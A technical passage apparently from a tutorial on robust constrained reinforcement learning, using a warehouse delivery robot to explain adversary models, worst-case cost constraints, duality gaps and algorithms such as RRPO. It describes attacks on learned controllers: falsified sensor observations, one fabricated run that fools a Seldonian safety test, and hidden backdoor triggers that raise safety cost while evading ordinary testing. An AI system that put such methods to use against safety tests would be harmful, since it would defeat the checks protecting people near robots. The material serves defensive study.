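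The notation for another agent comes from *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026). The function f gives the next state from the current state, the robot's action a and the other agent's action ā. The term ω is random noise that neither agent controls. The other agent has its own policy, π̄.

### How large a disturbance may be

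Most work on observation attacks limits the adversary to a ball around the true observation:

B(s) = {s̃ : ‖s̃ − s‖ ≤ ε}.

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change across many readings. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single reading, and the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length of the change. If a robot has 60 distance sensors and ε = 5 cm, all 60 can be wrong by 5 cm at once under the ℓ∞ norm. Under the ℓ2 norm, an adversary that spreads its change evenly can move each reading by only 0.65 cm.

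The size of the change that ε allows depends on the units of the readings. With ε = 0.05, an adversary can shift the robot's position reading by 5 cm if the software records metres, but only by 0.05 mm if it records millimetres. For a heading in radians, 0.05 is almost 3 degrees.

Published values therefore don't carry over from one task to another. On the simulated robots of Bullet-Safety-Gym, Liu and colleagues used an ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.05 for a car and 0.025 for a drone and a four-legged robot. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* uses values from 0.01 to 0.20 on the same suite, but only 0.003 to 0.007 on MetaDrive, a driving simulator. These limits apply to the raw readings and, according to the paper, are specific to each environment. In the paper's test on a physical robot, the policy received speed, turning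 rate, and 128 numbers from a neural network that compresses the camera image. An ε of 0.1 on one of those 128 numbers doesn't correspond to any length or angle that a person could check.

For a real robot, it is better to give each reading its own limit, |s̃_i − s_i| ≤ ε_i, in its own units. Dividing each reading by its ε_i turns this back into a single ball of radius 1. If an attacker can reach only the positioning system, ε_i is zero for every other reading.

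To set ε_i from sensor error, the tester can park the robot at surveyed points around the warehouse, compare the readings with the true values and choose a limit that the error rarely exceeds. Errors above the limit must be very rare because an episode has 1,000 steps. If 0.1% of readings fall outside the limit, an episode contains one such reading on average. To ensure that no more than 5% of episodes contain a reading outside the limit, at most 0.05/1,000 of readings, or one in 20,000, can fall outside it. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 cm, ε_i is then about 4 cm. Real sensors often have more large errors than a normal distribution predicts, so the tester would want well over 20,000 readings, including some from parts of the building where sensing is difficult.

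This use of measured error is cautious because it assumes that every error within the limit happens at the worst moment and in the worst direction, although ordinary noise is not chosen to cause harm.

Against a deliberate attacker, ε_i depends on how far the attacker can move a reading before something else stops the robot, not on past sensor error. Suppose the robot compares its reported position with the distance its wheels have turned, and halts if the two differ by more than 10 cm. If the attacker controls only the reported position, ε_i is about 10 cm. Without such a check, the attacker could report any position in the building.

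### Independent and gradual disturbances

The ball above applies separately at each step, so the adversary may place the robot 10 cm too far left at one step and 10 cm too far right at the next. Papers call such disturbances temporally independent because the limit at each step doesn't depend on earlier steps. The term is a little misleading, since the adversary can still plan the whole sequence.

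Temporally coupled disturbances must also stay close to the previous one. Writing p_t for the disturbance at step t, Xu and colleagues require

‖p_t − p_{t−1}‖ ≤ ε̄_t, where ε̄_t = ε̄_{t−1} + α‖p_{t−1}‖

and α is a number between 0 and 1. The larger the last disturbance was, the larger the next change may be. If the error starts at zero, the first change can be up to 1 cm and α = 0.1, the reported position can be wrong by 1 cm, then 2.1, 3.4 and 5.1 cm. This rule alone would let the error grow without limit, so the tester needs an outer ball as well.

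Gradual errors are realistic because a sensor that drifts out of calibration produces them, and so might an attacker who wants to avoid a check for sudden jumps. Averaging, a common remedy for noisy readings, does not remove them. If a robot averages its last 25 position readings, independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2 cm shrink to about 0.4 cm, but a steady offset of 2 cm does not shrink.

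Xu and colleagues argue that existing defences fail against coupled attacks. Within a given ball, however, coupling gives the adversary fewer options, since an adversary with no coupling rule could produce the same slow drift. A proven limit on cost for the whole ball therefore covers gradual attacks too. Their argument is stronger for defences trained only against short-sighted attackers, or for drift that eventually leaves the ball. Coupling also excludes wild jumps that no real sensor would make and that could force the policy to be needlessly cautious.

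### Fixed sets and adversaries that react

Some adversaries, such as other drivers, respond to what the agent does, unlike a wet floor. When a self-driving car merges into a busy lane, an aggressive merge may provoke another driver to block it, while hesitation may encourage others to speed up and close the gap. Ganguly and colleagues use this example to argue that a fixed uncertainty set cannot represent such behaviour and that the other driver needs an explicit policy, π̄, chosen to do the most harm to the car's policy.

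Their criticism is convincing for the sets that most papers use, which contain all dynamics within some statistical distance of a nominal model. Suppose the nominal model says that drivers refuse to yield 1% of the time, and the designer uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Considering only whether the driver yields, a set of radius 0.01 allows refusals up to about 2.7% of the time. Including a driver who always refuses requires a radius of at least ln 100, or about 4.6, and a set that large also includes a vast number of other changes, many of them absurd. If the nominal model gives refusal a probability of zero, no finite radius includes that driver.

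The claim that no fixed uncertainty set will work is too strong, however. In their model, the other driver's action depends only on the current state, so each possible π̄ determines the transition probabilities. Together, the transition probabilities for every possible π̄ form an uncertainty set. This set contains only those that a driver could produce, whereas a statistical ball contains any that are numerically close.

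A fixed range of friction values is a sensible model of the delivery robot's floor. To model a forklift, the tester should let an adversary that has seen the robot's policy control it, within the forklift's real speed and turning limits. Replaying recorded traffic would be a poor test because the recorded drivers don't react to the robot.

### What the adversary knows

An attacker who knows nothing about the policy can still add random errors to the readings. An attacker with a copy of the policy's networks can calculate how each small change to a reading would alter the robot's action. Liu and colleagues' strongest attacks also use the reward and cost critics.

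*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* assumes an attacker who has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a simulator of the task, and who can read and alter the robot's observations while it runs. The attacker cannot access the policy's networks or test inputs on the policy. On the physical robot, attacks based on the recordings drove it off the track in 17 of 19 runs, while random errors of the same size never did.

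Across 11 pairs of simulated policies, recordings from a different policy for the same task typically produced about the same cost as recordings from the policy under attack, with a median ratio of 1.03. A company that publishes driving logs may therefore gain little protection from keeping its networks secret.

The tester should normally assume that the attacker has full knowledge. Worst-case cost is defined as the maximum over every permitted disturbance, whether or not a real attacker could find it, and a tester who owns the policy already has the networks. Tests with a less informed attacker measure something narrower, such as whether someone who stole a week of logs could cause an accident. But more knowledge doesn't guarantee a better attack. In 7 of 15 simulated conditions, the attack based on recordings caused more cost than both of the attacks that used the policy's critics.

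### Corrupted training data and backdoors

An adversary can also act before the robot runs, by corrupting the data that developers use to train or approve a policy. *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) is an early analysis of Seldonian algorithms, which return a new policy only if recorded data show with high confidence that it meets a stated requirement. In this paper, the requirement is that the new policy performs at least as well as the current one. A safety test estimates the new policy's performance from runs of the current policy, subtracts a margin for error and rejects the new policy if the result is too low.

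Ozisik and Thomas let an attacker add k fabricated runs to the test data and found that even one could badly violate the guarantee. The test is vulnerable because of how it weights runs collected under an old policy. A run gets more weight if the new policy would have been more likely to take the same actions, and the test multiplies these likelihood ratios over the whole run. If a run has ten actions, each twice as likely under the new policy as under the old one, its weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

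Suppose the new policy's estimated performance from 1,000 genuine runs is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those runs have an average weight of 1. Adding one false run with a weight of 1,024 and a perfect score raises the weighted average to (200 + 1,024)/2,024, or about 0.60. The 95% margin of error is only about 0.04, so the test would accept this policy as a replacement for one whose true score is 0.5.

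Ozisik and Thomas's remedy limits the weight of any single run, but the user must supply an upper bound on the number of corrupt runs. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper, one reviewer doubted that users could set this bound realistically in every field, and another objected that nobody knows how much worse the worst case is than ordinary data errors. The results also cover only a narrow class of algorithms, though the approach is still in use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies a Seldonian safety test to language model training.

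More recent work studies backdoors, hidden responses that an attacker trains into the policy. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PNAct*, consider a user who pays someone else to train a policy or downloads a finished one. The policy behaves safely until a trigger pattern appears. In their simulations, the trigger was a specific arrangement of five vases on the floor. One policy had a mean cost of 22.9 in ordinary episodes, within the limit of 25, and 55.2 when the vases were in the trigger positions, while its reward rose slightly. In 40 of 45 combinations of task and training settings, mean cost was within the limit without the trigger and over it with the trigger, with no loss of reward. Policies without a backdoor had similar costs in both arrangements, so the vase positions alone did not explain the increase.

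Guo and colleagues report that existing defences do not address backdoors that raise cost. An ordinary safety test is likely to miss them. For example, if the delivery robot's trigger is a stack of pallets in a pattern that the tester never builds, the robot could pass thousands of episodes and withstand every attack that changes its readings by at most a few centimetres. Since nobody can try every pattern, a tester who did not oversee the training should state that the test does not cover backdoors.

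### Sets that are too small or too large

A small perturbation set can make a policy look more robust than it is. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks*, some cautious driving policies had zero cost at every ε up to 0.10, even when the attack used the policy's own networks. At ε = 0.20, the same policies had costs of 29 to 68 per 300-step episode. The zero-cost results were correct, but they did not show that the policies would be safe with sensor errors as large as 0.20.

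A low cost can also come from a weak attacker. Against a less cautious policy on the same task, the attack based on recordings caused a cost of only 1.88 at ε = 0.05, compared with 256.62 at ε = 0.20. Liu and colleagues recorded the cost of 184 for their car on the same task and at the same nominal ε of 0.05, with an attack that used the critics, so the smaller figure does not mean that 0.05 is harmless.

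If the set of allowed perturbations is too large, the constraint can rule out useful behaviour. Suppose the delivery robot must cross a corridor with a hazard zone along each side, and has 20 cm of clearance on both sides when centred. If its reported position can be wrong by up to 15 cm, a policy that aims for the middle still has 5 cm to spare. If the error can reach 25 cm, the adversary can push the robot into a hazard and keep it there for the whole crossing, say 60 steps. Under a mean budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode, the robot could then cross in only about four episodes out of ten. With a budget near zero and no other route, it would have to stay where it was.

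A robot that stands still whatever it observes is fully protected against false observations, because they cannot change its actions. A forklift can still hit it, or it can slide into a hazard if the floor is slippery enough.

Liu and colleagues' results include such policies. One drone had zero cost under every attack listed and a reward of about 0.3, compared with 346 for an ordinary agent. They attribute this to the training method, not the size of ε. A reader who saw only the costs would have ranked the drone first, so they excluded any agent that earned less than 30% of the ordinary agent's reward when not under attack. A tester can set a similar minimum reward and report cost at several values of ε to show where the policy starts to fail.

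A usable definition for the delivery robot might read: "At every step, the adversary may shift the reported position by up to 10 cm along each axis, but it may change the shift by at most 1 cm per step. It knows the policy's networks. It cannot alter the motors, the floor, other vehicles or the training data."

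## Writing the safety threshold as a worst-case constraint

With the adversary's powers settled, the designer can apply the budget to the highest mean cost that any permitted adversary can cause. Let ν stand for one permitted adversary, whichever part of the system it disturbs. J_r(π, ν) and J_c(π, ν) are the mean reward and mean cost of policy π when ν is at work. The problem is then:

max over π of min over ν of J_r(π, ν), subject to max over ν of J_c(π, ν) ≤ d.

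The designer first chooses a policy. An adversary who knows that policy then picks the disturbance that lowers its reward the most, and the reward that remains is the policy's score. A second adversary picks the disturbance that raises the policy's cost the most, and the constraint requires the mean cost under that disturbance to be at most d. The designer's problem is to find the policy with the highest worst-case reward among those that satisfy this constraint.

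"One policy stays within budget against every adversary" is a much stronger claim than "for every adversary, some policy stays within budget", because it requires the same policy to work in every case. The second claim could be true of a delivery robot that needs one policy for wet floors and another for dry ones, but if the robot can't tell whether the floor is wet, it can't know which policy to use.

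Researchers call this model a robust constrained Markov decision process, or RCMDP. It reduces to an ordinary CMDP when there is only one possible environment, and to a robust Markov decision process when there is no budget.

Some papers state the constraint the other way up. Ganguly and colleagues give each step a utility between 0 and 1 and require the lowest total utility that any adversary can cause to be at least b. If utility is 1 minus cost and every episode lasts N steps, then J_u = N − J_c, so

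min over ν of J_u(π, ν) ≥ b is the same as max over ν of J_c(π, ν) ≤ N − b.

The delivery robot's budget of 25 in 1,000 steps becomes b = 975. The cost limit and the utility threshold are not equivalent if episodes can end early. A robot that tips over on clear floor after 50 steps has a cost of 0, which is within the budget, but a utility of only 50, which is below b. Setting utility to minus the cost, with b = −d, makes the two constraints equivalent.

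### One policy under two attacks

Suppose a finished policy for the delivery robot can face only two attacks. "Slow" makes the robot hesitate, so it delivers fewer parcels and spends less time in hazard zones. "Lure" draws it onto a shortcut through a hazard zone, so it delivers slightly more. The last two columns show the reward minus λ times the cost, for λ = 1 and λ = 2.

| Adversary | Reward | Cost | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
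|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 90 | 80 |
| Slow | 40 | 5 | 35 | 30 |
| Lure | 110 | 60 | 50 | −10 |

The worst-case cost is 60, which exceeds the budget of 25, so the policy is infeasible. A tester who chooses the attack that lowers reward the most would pick "slow", record a cost of 5 and pass the policy.

With separate adversaries for reward and cost, as in the formula above, this policy has a guaranteed reward of 40 and a worst-case cost of 60. Each figure is a correct limit, although the two never occur under the same attack. A designer who can tolerate lost deliveries during an attack might instead maximise the nominal reward, J_r(π) without an adversary, under the same worst-case constraint. The policy then scores 100 but still fails the constraint, because its worst-case cost is still 60.

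A shared adversary must use a single attack to both lower the reward and raise the cost. This may describe a real attacker well, but what the designer learns depends on the attacker's objective. An attacker that minimises J_r − λJ_c scores 40 − 5λ with "slow" and 110 − 60λ with "lure", so it chooses "lure" only when λ exceeds 70/55, or about 1.27.

This can make an ordinary Lagrangian algorithm miss a safety violation. Suppose λ starts at 0 and the step size is 0.01. The shared adversary chooses "slow", the algorithm records a cost of 5, and the update is 0.01 × (5 − 25) = −0.2. λ can't go below 0, so it stays there and the algorithm never records the cost of 60. If λ starts at 2, the adversary chooses "lure" and each update raises λ by 0.35. The same policy therefore looks safe or far over budget depending on the starting value of λ.

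Ganguly and colleagues object to methods that merge reward and safety into one score and then look for a single adversary, because under attack the worst environment for reward may not be the worst one for cost. Merging the two is harmless in an ordinary CMDP, which has only one environment.

### Why strong duality can fail

The designer can keep the adversaries separate inside the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = min over ν of J_r(π, ν) − λ(max over ν of J_c(π, ν) − d).

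The policy in the table then scores 40 − 35λ, so any positive λ penalises it. But the order in which the algorithm solves the problem raises a second difficulty.

The original problem is to maximise over π the minimum of L over λ ≥ 0. Lagrangian algorithms solve the dual problem, which reverses the order. They find the best policy for a given λ, then look for the λ that minimises this best score. The dual's value is never below the original's. The two are equal, a property called strong duality, in ordinary CMDPs if at least one policy stays strictly below the safety budget.

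The usual proof of duality relies on how often a policy takes each action in each state. In a fixed environment, for any two policies, some third policy produces the average of their frequencies. Under attack, the worst-case environment depends on the policy, so the third policy may face a different one. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, construct a case where no policy produces the average. The usual proof therefore doesn't apply, though this doesn't show that duality fails.

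Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, give an example where it does fail. An agent moves between two states. Each step in the first state earns a reward of 1, and each step in the second earns a utility of 1. The agent always returns from the second state to the first. In the first state, it can stay or try to leave, and an attempt to leave fails with probability p. The discount factor is 0.5, so the weights of all steps sum to 2.

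If p is known, reward and utility always add up to 2, because every step earns one or the other. The trade-off between them is a straight line. Now let p be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. The worst case for reward is 0.25, when the agent leaves the rewarding state most easily, and the worst case for utility is 0.75. For a guaranteed utility of v, the guaranteed reward works out as

(2 − v)/(1 + v).

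This curve starts at a reward of 2 when the agent never leaves and ends at a reward of about 1.45 and a utility of 0.22 when the agent always tries to leave. Between these endpoints, the curve lies below the straight line joining them.

Suppose the agent must guarantee a utility of at least 0.1. The best policy tries to leave 42% of the time and guarantees a reward of 1.727. No value of λ leads a Lagrangian algorithm to this policy, because the curve lies below the straight line between its two ends, so one of the ends always scores higher. With λ below about 2.45, the higher-scoring policy never tries to leave and breaks the constraint. With λ above 2.45, it always tries to leave, which gives more than twice the required utility but a reward of only 1.45. The dual's value is 1.755, compared with 1.727 for the original problem.

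Ma and colleagues state a much larger gap, 21/22, for a required utility of 1, but no policy in the example can guarantee more than 0.22, so that requirement can't be met. The gap of 0.027 comes from their formulas with a requirement of 0.1, and it is enough to establish the point. If the designer evaluates reward at the nominal p = 0.5 and keeps the worst case for utility, the gap shrinks to about 0.010 but doesn't disappear.

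In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) prove that policy gradient methods, which improve a policy by many small changes, can get stuck even when λ has the right value. In their example, a change that improves the objective in one environment worsens the constraint in another. The two gradients cancel out, so the algorithm stops changing the policy, although another policy would improve the Lagrangian by at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)), or about 18.6 for a discount factor of 0.99.

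### Computing the worst-case cost

Every one of these methods needs the worst-case cost of a given policy. Let U(s, a) be the set of probability distributions that the adversary may choose for the next state after action a in state s. The robust Bellman equation for cost is

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [c(s, a) + γ max over p in U(s, a) of Σ_s′ p(s′)V(s′)].

The worst-case equation differs from the ordinary one only in the maximum. At each step, the adversary moves probability towards the next states with the highest future cost. The algorithm starts with V = 0 everywhere and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Wang and colleagues use the same equation for reward and utility, with a minimum in place of the maximum.

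For example, suppose the delivery robot is always either in an aisle or in a hazard zone, and each step in the hazard zone has a safety cost of 1. On a dry floor, the robot slips from the aisle into the zone with probability 0.01 per step and gets out with probability 0.2. On a wet floor, it slides more easily in both directions, so these probabilities rise to 0.05 and 0.5. The adversary can choose between the wet and dry values, and γ = 0.99.

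After one sweep, V is 0 for the aisle and 1 for the zone. In the second sweep, the adversary chooses the wet probability of slipping into the zone, so V for the aisle becomes 0.99 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.0495. It chooses the dry probability of getting out, which leaves a 0.8 probability of staying, so V for the zone becomes 1 + 0.99 × 0.8 × 1 = 1.792. With further sweeps, V settles at 19.2 for the aisle and 23.1 for the zone.

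Neither floor produces a cost that high. Starting from the aisle, the discounted cost is 4.5 if the floor is always dry and 8.9 if it is always wet. The equation has combined the worst feature of each floor. It assumes (s, a)-rectangularity, which means that the adversary can choose separately for every state and action:

U = the product of U(s, a) over all states s and actions a.

If the real set isn't rectangular, the equation gives an upper limit on the cost, which is safe but may be far too high. With a discounted budget of 10, the designer would reject a policy that stays within it on both floors. But if someone could wet and dry the floor as the robot moved around, 19.2 would be the correct worst-case cost. Wang and colleagues define the worst case over environments that may change at every step, and note that for a rectangular set the adversary can do equally well by fixing one choice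 for each state and action.

Weaker assumptions give less cautious answers. Under s-rectangularity, the adversary still chooses separately for each state but must make one joint choice for all the actions there. The introduction *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) likens the (s, a) version to a game in which the adversary responds after seeing the robot's action, and the s version to one in which both move at once, so a policy can gain by randomising. A third version, r-rectangularity, builds all the transition probabilities from a small number of shared factors that the adversary varies independently. It would suit a warehouse where one patch of worn floor coating affects several aisles.

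False observations fit the same scheme if the adversary may choose any observation in the ball B(s) at every step. For a given policy, the equation becomes

V(s) = max over s̃ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a|s̃) [c(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a)V(s′)].

Here s is still the true state. If a rule limits the change in position error to 1 cm per step, the steps are no longer independent. The tester can restore independence by adding the current error to the state, but this makes the problem larger. For a robot with continuous sensors, a neural network has to estimate V, and its estimate is no longer a guaranteed limit.

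Without any such structure, even approximating the worst-case cost of one policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites this hardness result from earlier work. If the set contains only a few environments, as with the two floors, the tester can evaluate the policy in each, but finding the best policy can still be hard.

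### Searching for a reward target

The epigraph form avoids the multiplier λ altogether. It introduces a reward target y and looks for the highest target that a feasible policy can guarantee. For each y, let

Δ_y(π) = max{y − min over ν of J_r(π, ν), max over ν of J_c(π, ν) − d}.

The first term is the policy's shortfall from the target and the second is its excess over the budget. A policy with Δ_y(π) ≤ 0 meets both requirements. In 2024, Kitamura and colleagues proposed the following search, stated here for reward instead of their objective cost:

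1. Choose a target halfway between the highest y known to be possible and the lowest y believed to be impossible.
2. Improve the policy in small steps, each time reducing whichever of the two terms is larger.
3. If Δ_y reaches zero or less, raise the target. Otherwise lower it, and return to the first step.

If the range for y starts at 0 to 100, ten rounds narrow it to a width of about 0.1. With a target of 50, the policy in the earlier table has a reward shortfall of 10 and a cost excess of 35, so the algorithm works on cost first. Since it never adds the two gradients, they can't cancel out as they do in the Lagrangian.

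Kitamura and colleagues claimed that this search always finds a nearly optimal policy, with a number of worst-case evaluations that grows as 1/ε⁴ for a permitted error of ε, up to logarithmic factors. They have since withdrawn the claim because the proof did not account for several environments being equally bad for the current policy. If their slopes are −1 and +1, the average is zero, so a policy can look optimal even though the algorithm could find an improvement for each environment on its own.

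In 2026, Kitamura and colleagues gave an example with three states and two possible environments. Always taking the first action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, and always taking the second has a worst-case cost of 0.505. Any small change to the second policy raises the worst-case cost, so an algorithm that starts there and takes small enough steps stays close to it.

They also prove that no efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy in every RCMDP with a rectangular set of environments unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Even deciding whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard when the problem may have many constraints. With one cost budget and a rectangular set, the designer can check feasibility by using robust dynamic programming to find the policy with the lowest worst-case cost and comparing that cost with d.

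Withdrawing the guarantee affects reward more than safety. If the inner search gets stuck, the algorithm may reject an achievable reward target and use a lower one, or return no policy at all. But any policy it finds with Δ_y(π) ≤ 0 is within budget against every permitted adversary, provided the worst-case evaluation is correct.

Kitamura and colleagues also show that this kind of descent succeeds if either every policy has only one worst-case environment or the same actions would improve a policy in all of its worst-case environments. A designer can often satisfy the first condition by penalizing the adversary for moving away from the nominal environment, which removes ties between worst-case environments. But ties are normal in the epigraph form. At the best target, a policy that uses its whole budget has both terms at zero, and the environment that limits its reward may differ from the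 one that limits its safety. The number of steps needed for the guarantee also grows as 1/(1 − γ)^18, which is 10^36 for γ = 0.99, so it offers little practical reassurance.

*Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (Varagapriya, 2025) starts from a similar auxiliary variable but solves the problem as one large mathematical programme. The method requires an s-rectangular set with suitable linear and quadratic limits. Strong duality does hold for the adversary's part of this problem, so the designer can replace "for every environment" with a list of ordinary constraints. Some of these constraints multiply two unknowns, which makes the programme non-convex and hard to solve. The method also considers only policies that depend on the current state, and Varagapriya acknowledges that this can exclude the best policy.

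### Acting only on violations

Another approach is to leave safety alone until the policy breaks the constraint. The algorithm of Ma and colleagues, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), switches between goals instead of weighing them against each other. At each iteration it estimates the worst-case reward and the worst-case value of each constraint, and then:

- If a constraint fails by more than a tolerance δ, it improves the policy on that constraint.
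- If the constraints hold but the reward is more than δ below the current target, it improves the policy on reward.
- If both are acceptable, it saves the policy and makes its reward the new target.

In the third case, the published pseudocode changes only the target, so an implementation seems to need another step to change the policy. Saving the best feasible policy is the main change from CRPO, an earlier algorithm that can oscillate around the constraint boundary and draws its final policy at random from those it collected.

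RRPO's guarantee depends on the size of the uncertainty set, measured by c, the largest total variation distance between two permitted environments. This distance is the most that the probability of any next event can differ between them. For the two warehouse floors, c is 0.3, because the chance of leaving the hazard zone is 0.2 on one and 0.5 on the other. After T iterations, the expected loss of reward is at most a term that shrinks as 1/√T plus a term proportional to c. The permitted violation has the same two parts, and more training shrinks only the first part of each.

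The theorem assumes accurate worst-case evaluation and requires every policy to visit every state with some minimum frequency, even in its worst environment. Ma and colleagues added the term in c after a public review found a mistake in an earlier version of the proof. They acknowledge that a policy trained only on the nominal environment has a similar error term, so the theory doesn't show that RRPO is safer than ignoring the adversary. The case for RRPO therefore rests on the experiments.

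Ma and colleagues trained CRPO and RRPO in a small grid world without slipping, then tested them with slipping. CRPO took the shortest path, which was dangerous on a slippery surface, while RRPO took a longer, safer one. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, they set a speed limit and increased gravity from 0.0025 to 0.003. Both algorithms reached the goal under normal gravity, but RRPO broke the speed limit much less often under stronger gravity. On HalfCheetah, RRPO stayed within an energy limit and earned more reward than a robust Lagrangian method. These results are encouraging, but the experimenters chose slipping and stronger gravity in advance, and a search for the most harmful change might find a worse one.

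RHC-UCRL, the algorithm of Ganguly and colleagues, uses a rectified penalty. In terms of cost, it maximises over π the minimum over ν of

J_r(π, ν) − λ(J_c(π, ν) − d)_+,

where the subscript + again takes the positive part. A policy within budget pays nothing and gets no credit for unused budget. The ordinary Lagrangian does give such credit. At λ = 1, it scores "slow" in the earlier table at 40 − (5 − 25) = 60, so an infeasible policy appears to have earned a bonus for safety.

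This formula still has a shared adversary. In the table, "slow" scores 40 and "lure" scores 110 − 35λ, so the adversary chooses "lure" and reveals the violation only if λ is above 2. A smaller violation needs a larger λ. If "lure" had a cost of 26 instead of 60, λ would have to exceed 70. In general, a fixed λ can miss violations as large as the range of possible rewards divided by λ. Ganguly and colleagues therefore set λ high, and in their theorem it can grow with the number of training episodes.

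RHC-UCRL also has to learn the environment's dynamics, so after each episode it updates a model of them and a range of plausible errors around that model. It chooses the agent's policy using the dynamics in this range that are most favourable to the agent, which encourages exploration, and the adversary's policy using the least favourable. It then runs both policies together to collect more data. The designer must therefore be able to control the adversary during training, which is easy in a simulator but not on a real road.

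Ganguly and colleagues prove that the average violation and the average loss of reward per episode both tend to zero as training continues. An episode's violation is its expected shortfall in utility, counted as zero if there is no shortfall. Individual training episodes can still be unsafe. The proof requires smooth dynamics and policies, error ranges that contain the true dynamics with high probability, and dynamics that are easy enough to learn. The bound also contains a factor C^H, where H is the episode length and C is greater than 1. Even if C is only 1.1, this factor is about 10^41 for a 1,000-step episode, so the bound is too large to be useful for the delivery robot.

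The experiments used two small tasks, in which an adversary disturbed either the speed and rotation of a cart and pole or the angle and rotation of a pendulum. On the cart and pole, RHC-UCRL reached a reward close to the maximum of 500 and kept its cost below the limit of 30. The comparison algorithm, RH-UCRL, received slightly less reward and stayed over the limit from about episode 1,000. On the pendulum, RH-UCRL got a higher reward than RHC-UCRL but was unsafe throughout. Because RH-UCRL has no safety constraint, these results show the value of having one, but not whether a rectified penalty works better than a Lagrangian with separate adversaries.

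### Where duality returns

Strong duality can hold again if the designer changes the set of policies being considered. Ma and colleagues mention a 2024 proof by Zhang and co-authors that uses a different policy space, and Ganguly and colleagues cite another result for restricted policy classes.

In the two-state example, the gap closes if the agent can draw one of two policies at the start of each episode and follow it to the end. With probability 0.55 it draws the policy that never tries to leave the first state, and with probability 0.45 the one that always tries to. Its guaranteed utility is then 0.45 × 0.222 = 0.1, exactly the required level, and its guaranteed reward is 1.755. This reward equals the dual's value, which no policy that randomises afresh at each step can reach.

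The same idea works for any finite list of policies if the designer chooses only the probability of drawing each one. Mean reward and mean cost under a given adversary are then weighted averages of the individual policies' means. Worst-case reward is the minimum of these averages over adversaries, so it is concave in the probabilities, and worst-case cost is the maximum, so it is convex. Maximising worst-case reward under a limit on worst-case cost therefore has no duality gap, as long as some mixture has a worst-case cost strictly below the limit. The solution is the best mixture of the listed policies, though policies outside the list might do better.

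Duality also holds if the adversary can change rewards and costs but not transitions. Every policy then faces the same transitions, so some policy can again achieve the average of any two policies' visiting frequencies. An attacker who moves the hazard zones before an episode, within limits that don't affect how the robot moves, would fit this case if the robot's observations stayed the same. Slippery floors and false sensor readings don't fit, because they change where the robot goes.

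A Lagrangian method may still be useful when duality fails. Wang and colleagues' algorithm follows the true gradients of both worst-case values, whereas earlier heuristics evaluated the policy in its worst-case environment but updated it as if that environment were fixed. They prove that the algorithm converges to a stationary point, where small changes no longer help, and that the resulting policy is feasible. The proof assumes that some policy exceeds the required utility by a margin ζ, which bounds the best multiplier above by 2/(ζ(1 − γ)). The algorithm may miss the best policy. In the two-state example, always trying to leave is feasible but gives up about 16% of the possible reward.

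### Limiting the worst-case violation rate

The worst-case constraint takes the maximum over adversaries, but J_c is still an average over episodes. Suppose a policy with a budget of 25 faces two possible adversaries:

| Adversary | Episode costs | Mean cost | Over-budget rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% at 300, the rest at 0 | 30 | 10% |
| B | 90% at 26, the rest at 0 | 23.4 | 90% |

Adversary A has the higher mean cost, so a tester who looks only for the worst mean would report an over-budget rate of 10% and miss the 90% that B can cause. The policy fails the mean constraint because of A. If retraining reduced A's over-budget episodes from 10% to 8%, the worst-case mean would be 24 and the policy would pass, even though B could still push 90% of episodes over budget.

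To prevent this, the designer can limit the rate directly:

max over ν of P(C > d) ≤ δ,

where P depends on both the policy and the adversary, and C is the episode cost. With δ = 5%, no permitted adversary may push more than one episode in 20 over budget. For events that are unacceptable even once, C > 0 replaces C > d.

This constraint is harder to evaluate because, as with any violation rate, the effect of the next unsafe step depends on the cost so far. The robust Bellman equation therefore has to keep track of the accumulated cost k and the time t. If W_t(s, k) is the worst-case probability of finishing over budget from that point, then

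W_t(s, k) = Σ_a π(a|s) max over p in U(s, a) of Σ_s′ p(s′)W_{t+1}(s′, k + c(s, a)),

and at the end of the episode W is 1 if k exceeds d and 0 otherwise. With a cost of 0 or 1 per step, the delivery robot needs 27 values of k, from 0 to 25 plus "over budget", at each of 1,000 time steps. The table is 27,000 times as large as one that records only the state. If costs can take any value, the designer also has to round them.

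The equation lets the adversary respond to the running total, for example by saving its most damaging move until the robot has almost used up its budget. A real attacker who watches the robot could do this. A wet floor cannot respond to the total, so in that case the result is an upper limit and may again be too cautious.

Training is also harder because the rate gives only a sparse signal, and the multiplier methods still struggle with separate adversaries. Ma and colleagues mention a 2022 method by Jung and co-authors that uses the tail of the cost distribution to limit the probability of excessive cost, but it does not include an adversary.

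A designer can avoid the larger problem by using a stricter mean constraint, because Markov's inequality holds for each adversary separately. For whole-number costs,

if max over ν of J_c(π, ν) ≤ δ(d + 1), then max over ν of P(C > d) ≤ δ.

For a budget of 25 and a rate of 5%, the limit of 1.3 therefore applies to the worst-case mean. The designer can then use any method for worst-case means, including adversarial training, but this limit may rule out policies that meet the 5% limit. Keeping the worst-case CVaR of the worst 5% of episodes within 25 also guarantees the rate and is less strict, but the algorithm must estimate the tail of the cost distribution under attack.

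## Testing a policy's safety cost under attack

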